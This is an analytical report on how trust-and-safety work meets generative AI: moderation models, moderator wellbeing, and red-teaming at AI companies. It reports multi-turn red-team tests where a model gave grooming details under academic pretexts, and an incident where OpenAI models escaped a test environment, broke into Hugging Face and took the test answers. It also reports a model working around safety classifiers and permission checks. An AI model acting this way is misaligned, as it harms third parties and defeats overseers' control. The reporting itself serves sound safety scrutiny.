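*How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026) draws on workshops with 43 experts on child safety, elections, hate and harassment, scams, and violent extremism. The team, mostly Google researchers, held one six-hour workshop for each field at a Google office between March 2024 and January 2025. Participants described their experiences with generative AI, discussed how attackers might use it, and wrote optimistic stories about how it might be used against abuse in two years' time.

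The experts expected attackers to gain speed, reach and new recruits. A romance scammer who once messaged a few people by hand could use a dashboard to supervise chatbots writing to many more, in languages the scammer doesn't speak. Extremists could present propaganda as anime or jokes that break no rule. The experts hoped defenders would gain faster sorting of reports, help tracing scammers' payments, and chatbots that guide victims through the reporting systems of several platforms.

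The expected balance between abusers and defenders differed by field. Child safety experts feared that an endless supply of new images would overwhelm systems built on hash matching. Scam experts expected an arms race that would stay roughly even. Election experts thought AI might change little because defences already failed to keep up with false information, and the low deepfake counts from 2024 are consistent with that view.

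The study is best read as a well-informed list of things to measure. It can't show how often the attacks it describes happen or whether a defence works, because nobody measured attacks or tested tools. With one group per field, it also can't show how common these opinions are among T&S staff. Google hosted and paid the participants and gave them a lesson on generative AI. Asking them for optimistic stories probably also drew out more hopes for defenders than an open question would have.

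### Human-rights objections and the replies

Some of those experts welcomed automated moderation but worried about privacy and other human rights. A wrong flag can suppress lawful speech, and errors may be more common in some languages than in others. Zentropi trained and tested the first CoPE only in English, and warns that CoPE-B may do worse outside US English. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard in several languages, but only as a chatbot, and the *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* cautions that these tests do not directly assess how well the model classifies content under a supplied policy.

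Hate and harassment experts in Kelley's study said that many languages have no human moderators, and hoped LLMs could fill the gap. Comparing LLMs with having no human moderators is fair, but it needs evidence. A platform can gather some by having fluent speakers label a sample of posts in each language before it deploys the model.

Palla and colleagues also worry about power. If platforms rely on a few companies' models, they may drop rules those models handle badly and converge on the same simple standards, much as US television did under its broadcasting code in the 1950s. Practitioners answer that open models let each community write its own rules. Tech Policy Press' *AI Is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale* describes a policy that flags requests to alter photos of real people but not requests for new pictures of fictional characters.

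The reply addresses who writes the rules better than it addresses who makes the models. CoPE is built on Google's Gemma and was trained largely on labels from a GPT-4 tool, so a misreading common to those models could affect every platform that uses CoPE.

The same flexibility would also help censors. Chakrabarti and colleagues cite a Freedom House finding that laws in at least 21 countries require or encourage platforms to use machine learning to remove disfavoured political, social or religious speech. They proposed licences that prohibit mass surveillance, but admitted that enforcement would be hard. Zentropi nevertheless chose the permissive Apache 2.0 licence for CoPE-B so that all platforms could use it, and the documentation discourages surveillance but does not prohibit it.

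Appeals are the hardest problem. Palla and colleagues point out that a wrong decision may come from the policy, the model's interpretation of it, or both. CoPE outputs only a digit, with no reasons. A model that gives reasons offers users something to contest, but the reasons may not settle the dispute. Majumdar and colleagues asked two models to cite the rules behind their decisions, and where the models disagreed, the human judges often disagreed about which was right. The same model will often repeat its first answer on appeal, so a person needs to review the appeal. Zentropi itself advises against using CoPE-B for high-stakes decisions without human review.

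### Moderators' jobs and wellbeing

That advice depends on the platform still employing human reviewers. One of Kelley's hate and harassment experts described how a platform might stop doing so. AI would handle the obvious hate speech, leaving people with coded remarks and cases that depend on context. A manager might then see cheap computers catching the worst material while expensive staff tried to decide whether a post was a poem, and fire the staff. Kelley and colleagues recorded this as a fear and did not count job losses. In the error-rate example, a platform without reviewers would have to either let the model act on 49,500 wrong flags or make it more cautious and miss more violations.

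The main promise for moderators who stay is less exposure to traumatic material, because a model can do the first sorting. ROOST's free review software can also help in simpler ways, by showing images in grey, blurring them and muting videos by default. Individual reviewers can adjust these settings, according to ROOST's *Meet Coop V.0*.

The work that remains may be more tiring, though. One moderator in Kelley's study used to want automation to handle the easy 95% of cases, but had come to value them. Moderators who see only close calls lose the satisfaction of banning an obvious offender and the chance to learn where their team's limits are by discussing simpler cases.

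Counting the disturbing images a moderator sees would miss this kind of strain. TSPA addressed this measurement problem in a three-part series in 2026. The first session, on 28 April, was about what employers should measure, and covered mental load and moral distress as well as exposure to content. The second, on 7 October, covered the questionnaires and other instruments employers use. In its announcement, TSPA noted that most of these came from outside moderation, and asked whether they were keeping up as AI changed the job. The series is meant to produce a shared guide to measuring moderators' wellbeing and acting on the results.

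## Red-teaming and the overlap with AI companies, to 2026

T&S staff at an AI company write rules for what the company's product may produce, then red-team the product by trying to make it break them. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has run such tests against its usage policy since 2023. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes the team responsible, Safeguards, which includes specialists in policy, enforcement, data science, threat intelligence and engineering.

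### From a written rule to a test

Suppose a company is about to release a chatbot, and its policy forbids helping anyone deceive voters. The team first lists who might break that rule. Magid reported that at TrustCon in 2026, David Orr, Anthropic's head of Safeguards, said the company considers everyone from sophisticated criminals to "chaos actors", and also well-meaning people who misuse the model by accident. The list might include a paid campaign operative, a prankster and a novelist writing about a stolen election.

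Staff then write test requests based on the rule. Some plainly break it, such as asking for a message that gives voters the wrong polling day. Others sound similar but are harmless, such as asking how polling days are set. The team needs both kinds because a chatbot that refused to discuss elections at all would get a perfect score on the first kind.

The simplest tests consist of one request and one answer. In longer tests, a simulated user works towards the forbidden result over several messages. At Anthropic, policy experts describe this user's character, aims and tactics, and a Claude model writes the messages. Claude models also grade the answers, with human review as a further check.

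When the chatbot fails, the team can ask for changes to its training, rewrite its standing instructions or add a classifier that monitors conversations. The team then has to rerun both sets of requests, since a fix may make the chatbot refuse harmless questions. Orr said that Anthropic prefers to find problems before release because retraining a model later takes a lot of time and resources.

Before the 2024 US election, Anthropic and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, examined when Claude might give outdated voting information. Anthropic then added a banner that sent users to an authoritative source. By April 2026 it was testing whether its models looked up current information themselves, and it reported that two of them searched the web for 92% and 95% of a set of questions about the midterm elections. Anthropic also built a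 way to disable a tool for operating a computer on suspicious accounts, after tests before launch showed that the tool could help spammers.

### Child-safety and election results

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives test results for Claude Fable 5.1, which the company released that September. The table shows the share of harmful requests, or of whole conversations, that the model handled acceptably. The middle column is for the model as developers access it directly, and the last is for Anthropic's consumer chatbot, which adds a system prompt (standing instructions that include safety rules).

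| Test | No system prompt | Consumer chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Child safety, single requests | 99.90% | 99.98% |
| Child safety, conversations | 84% (± 6) | 100% |
| Elections, single requests | 99.67% | 100% |
| Elections, conversations | 90% (± 5) | 88% (± 6) |

The model almost never failed on single requests, and it refused almost none of the harmless ones. It had more trouble in longer conversations, where Anthropic's reviewers found that it sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set.

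In the child-safety conversations, the model refused openly abusive requests but sometimes gave specifics about grooming when the user offered an academic or protective reason. Anthropic argues that these answers would not help an abuser much, because child-protection literature contains the same detail. That is plausible, although Anthropic is judging its own product. The system prompt removed the child-safety failures but made no measurable difference to the election conversations. A developer who builds on the model without adding safety instructions therefore gets noticeably weaker protection for children.

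The election tests also show how hard some answers are to grade. One simulated user asked for a scene in a novel that involved a deceptive phone call about polling locations. The model wrote the scene but left out the caller's script, which would have worked just as well outside the novel. Another user kept asking for a list of invented political supporters. The model kept refusing, but in doing so described how someone could compile one.

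The simulated users were trying to cause trouble, so these percentages are not failure rates for ordinary users. Anthropic also switched off some protections for the tests, including live monitoring, so its customers should be safer than the table suggests. But Anthropic wrote the policy, and its models played the users and helped grade the answers. A real offender may also try something that neither the policy experts nor Claude thought of.

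Anthropic separately measured what the model could do if it didn't refuse. It assigned a version with less safety training to run a weeks-long campaign to discourage voters on simulated social networks that banned accounts and limited posting, as T&S teams do on real platforms. The model scored 29.5 out of 32, against 24 for its predecessor. Anthropic said the result was inconclusive on whether the model could manipulate real people, because the score was near the maximum and the voters were also simulated.

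### Testing for CSAM without making it

Testing an image generator for CSAM carries a legal risk that testing a chatbot for election lies does not, because a successful test produces an illegal image. The tester may commit a crime by making or keeping it. When Thorn published its safety-by-design principles in 2024, US federal law had no exception for companies testing their own models in this way.

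A company can still test indirectly by checking whether a model produces adult sexual images and whether it produces realistic images of children, and treating a model that does both as dangerous. But this can't show whether a determined offender could get past the model's refusals.

In November 2025 the British government proposed an exception in an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill. The exception would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection bodies, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether models can produce CSAM. This authorisation would not protect a company that ran the same tests in California.

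The problem is smaller for Anthropic, because Claude produces only text. Anthropic's testers tested whether it would help build or run systems for making and distributing CSAM or NCII. A few answers contained some technical help, and Anthropic's additional safeguards made these less frequent.

### People who moved between the fields

T&S vendors were selling red-teaming to AI developers by 2024. ActiveFence advertised the service on the same page as an invitation to meet its staff at that year's TrustCon. Public accounts of the conference contain little about how attendees discussed red-teaming. Neither Magid's report on 2026 nor the journalist Casey Newton's on 2025 describes a session devoted to it, though each writer covered only part of the programme. Orr's remarks on types of abuser are the closest either report comes to the subject.

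The movement of people into AI companies is easier to document. Dave Willner, who taught prompted classification at TrustCon, co-wrote the first version of the TSPA curriculum's chapter on creating and enforcing policy, according to TSPA. He later became responsible for similar work as OpenAI's head of T&S, a post he has since left.

AI companies also recruit specialists in subjects that few social networks needed to cover. Constantin (July 2026) reported in *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* that Anthropic was advertising for analysts to stop its models from helping anyone build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Experience moderating hate speech would help an analyst write and enforce a policy against this, but the analyst also needs to know which questions about chemistry are dangerous.

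Job advertisements and individual careers do not show how many people have moved. TrustCon's total attendance does not show this either, because it does not separate AI companies' staff from other attendees.

### Is AI safety the next stage of trust and safety?

Del Harvey, TSPA's chair, appeared on stage with Orr at TrustCon in July 2026. Harvey argued that AI safety is the next stage of trust and safety rather than a new discipline, and that it needs the skills T&S staff had developed by fighting spam and abusive content.

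Harvey is largely right about misuse by people. Once Claude is in use, much of the Safeguards team's work resembles that of a social network's moderators. The team compares uploaded images with hashes of known CSAM, runs classifiers over conversations, and warns or bans accounts. Some of its classifiers are Claude models that follow a written prompt, much like the method Willner taught. The team also summarises large numbers of interactions to find campaigns whose individual messages look harmless, as platform investigators do with networks of fake accounts.

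An AI company can change what its model writes, whereas a social network can delete a user's post but can't make the user write a different one. For example, if a classifier suspects that a user wants to generate spam, the system can add instructions that change Claude's answer.

AI companions, chatbots that people use for company or emotional support, are a less comfortable fit. At the same conference, Nina Bual, co-founder of the online-safety education company Cyberlite, presented research which found that 72% of US teenagers had used an AI companion and nearly 40% of British teenagers relied on chatbots for advice or companionship. The US figure is weak evidence of dependence, since it may include teenagers who tried a companion only once. About a third of the students worried more about losing their critical thinking skills than about AI taking their jobs. Bual recommended teaching them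 with data and real cases, which they preferred to awareness campaigns.

A teenager who confides in an AI companion breaks no rule, and there may be no abuser to ban. Any harm comes from the product's replies and from how heavily the teenager relies on them. Trust and safety teams can still help through safety by design and by testing those replies. For example, in Anthropic's simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 responded appropriately 60% of the time without a system prompt and 94% with one. Reviewers noticed that it sometimes treated self-harm as an effective way to cope. Anthropic changed the consumer chatbot's instructions before launch, which partly fixed the problem. That chatbot is limited to adults, so these results don't show how AI companions respond to teenagers.

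Harvey's claim is weakest where a model acts against its developer's intentions. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had left an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring the models' hacking ability and had deliberately reduced their tendency to refuse. The models found a way onto the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and took them from its database. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that the intrusion involved tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend.

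A list of likely abusers would not have helped here, because OpenAI's own staff were running the test and no outsider had asked the models to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI said the evidence suggested that the models were only trying to solve the test. T&S teams have long dealt with products that cause unintended harm, such as recommendation systems that lead users to abusive material, but those systems do not search for a way out of the company's network, as these models did.

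Parts of the response resembled T&S work. Security staff at both companies noticed unusual activity, and Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. But OpenAI's planned remedies were stronger containment, tighter access controls, more monitoring of internal tests and better alignment, which means getting a model to pursue what its developers intend. A policy writer can add a rule against breaking into other companies, but getting a model to follow it while pursuing a difficult goal is mainly a problem for security engineers and machine-learning researchers.

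Anthropic's system card covers misuse and alignment in separate parts. The alignment part reports rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to finish a user's task. In these cases the user may have done nothing wrong, so enforcement against the account would not address the cause.

TrustCon's closing session, a live podcast, discussed the OpenAI incident within days, according to Techdirt's *Ctrl-Alt-Speech* (2026). One of the speakers was Zoe Darme, a director at Google whose work covers trust and information products. The discussion is not evidence that T&S teams had taken on responsibility for containing models.

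Some critics of content moderation also see the two fields as continuous and object to both. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) compares AI safety specialists with what it calls the "censorship industry" and points to people who previously worked against disinformation. It also criticises METR, which evaluates advanced AI models. Some people, such as Willner, have worked in both fields. But METR's contribution to Anthropic's system card was about whether the model could automate AI research, which has little to do with deciding what people may say online.

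### Silence, and dependence on employers

A year before Harvey and Orr's conversation, Newton went to TrustCon looking for resistance to the employers' retreat from content moderation. Technology companies had laid off T&S staff, and Meta had loosened its rules on hate speech. In Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* (2025), Newton complained that he had waited more than half a year for one leader in the field to resign in protest, write an article or speak on the record.

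TSPA's executive director, Charlotte Willner, addressed the mood in an opening speech, saying that "so many things are not getting better" and that institutions had proved fragile. Willner criticised the launch of a version of the chatbot Grok for children, but did not name the companies or executives responsible for the wider retreat. The panels Newton found covered nudification apps, age checks, identifying AI-generated content and using AI to moderate. Newton feared that trust and safety would come to resemble human resources, a department that appears to serve people but mainly protects the company from legal trouble.

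The article drew an unusually large response, which Newton published in Platformer's *Trust and safety workers on why they're not speaking out* (2025). Some readers agreed, including Matheus Bevilacqua, who had worked on T&S at Uber and Zoom and wrote that the work had shifted from protecting people to ticking legal boxes. Others replied that Newton was blaming staff for their executives' decisions.

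Workers stayed silent largely out of fear. They expected to lose their jobs if they spoke out, and doubted that another company would hire them while the industry was shrinking and the big platforms were moving in the same direction. They also feared for their safety, and several mentioned the harassment Yoel Roth faced after resigning as Twitter's head of T&S.

Other replies questioned whether speaking out would work. Chris Roberts, a T&S leader writing in a personal capacity, argued that the job can succeed only behind the scenes, through guidance to enforcement teams and arguments inside the company. Another worker defended the EU's Digital Services Act, which Newton had partly blamed for turning an idealistic profession into a compliance department. The worker argued that the older idealism had failed and that the law sets a minimum companies must meet even when their executives lose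 interest.

These replies explain why individuals kept quiet, but they are weaker evidence that quiet work succeeds. Roberts's kind of influence leaves little public evidence, so outsiders can't easily tell a team that prevented a bad decision from one that lost the argument. Newton's demand also didn't suit TSPA, which had promised at its launch not to lobby and depends on employers for part of its income. A panel on nudification apps may have helped more victims than a public protest would have, but it could not restore a policy that Meta had already dropped.

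Safety staff at AI companies depend on their employers in much the same way. The company pays them, decides when to release a model and controls much of what outsiders learn about the tests. Anthropic ran most of Fable 5.1's evaluations itself.

Barrett (2026) reports in *AI safety shake-up* that safety researchers publicly left both OpenAI and Anthropic in February 2026, warning of risks. One was Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic. Kara (2026), in *Resignation of Mrinank Sharma from Anthropic and the Future of AI Safety*, interprets his departure as a sign that defence demands and geopolitical competition were beginning to override companies' safeguards, but one resignation is limited evidence for such a broad conclusion.

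The resignations show that some AI safety staff could do what Newton had wanted from T&S leaders. Researchers with scarce skills in a growing industry can probably find other work more easily than moderators in a shrinking one. Staff who enforce an AI company's usage policy may be closer to the moderators' position, and the February departures are weak evidence of what they could do. Resigning ends a person's access to the next model and any chance of changing it from inside.

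Outside evaluators reduce this dependence somewhat. Anthropic lists METR and government institutes in Britain and the US among the bodies that have tested its models. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI arranged for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to assess the models' behaviour and publish the terms of their work. The evaluators' jobs do not depend on OpenAI, but they need its cooperation to examine unreleased models and records. METR said its work on Anthropic's model was not meant to verify whether the company had complied with its own safety thresholds.
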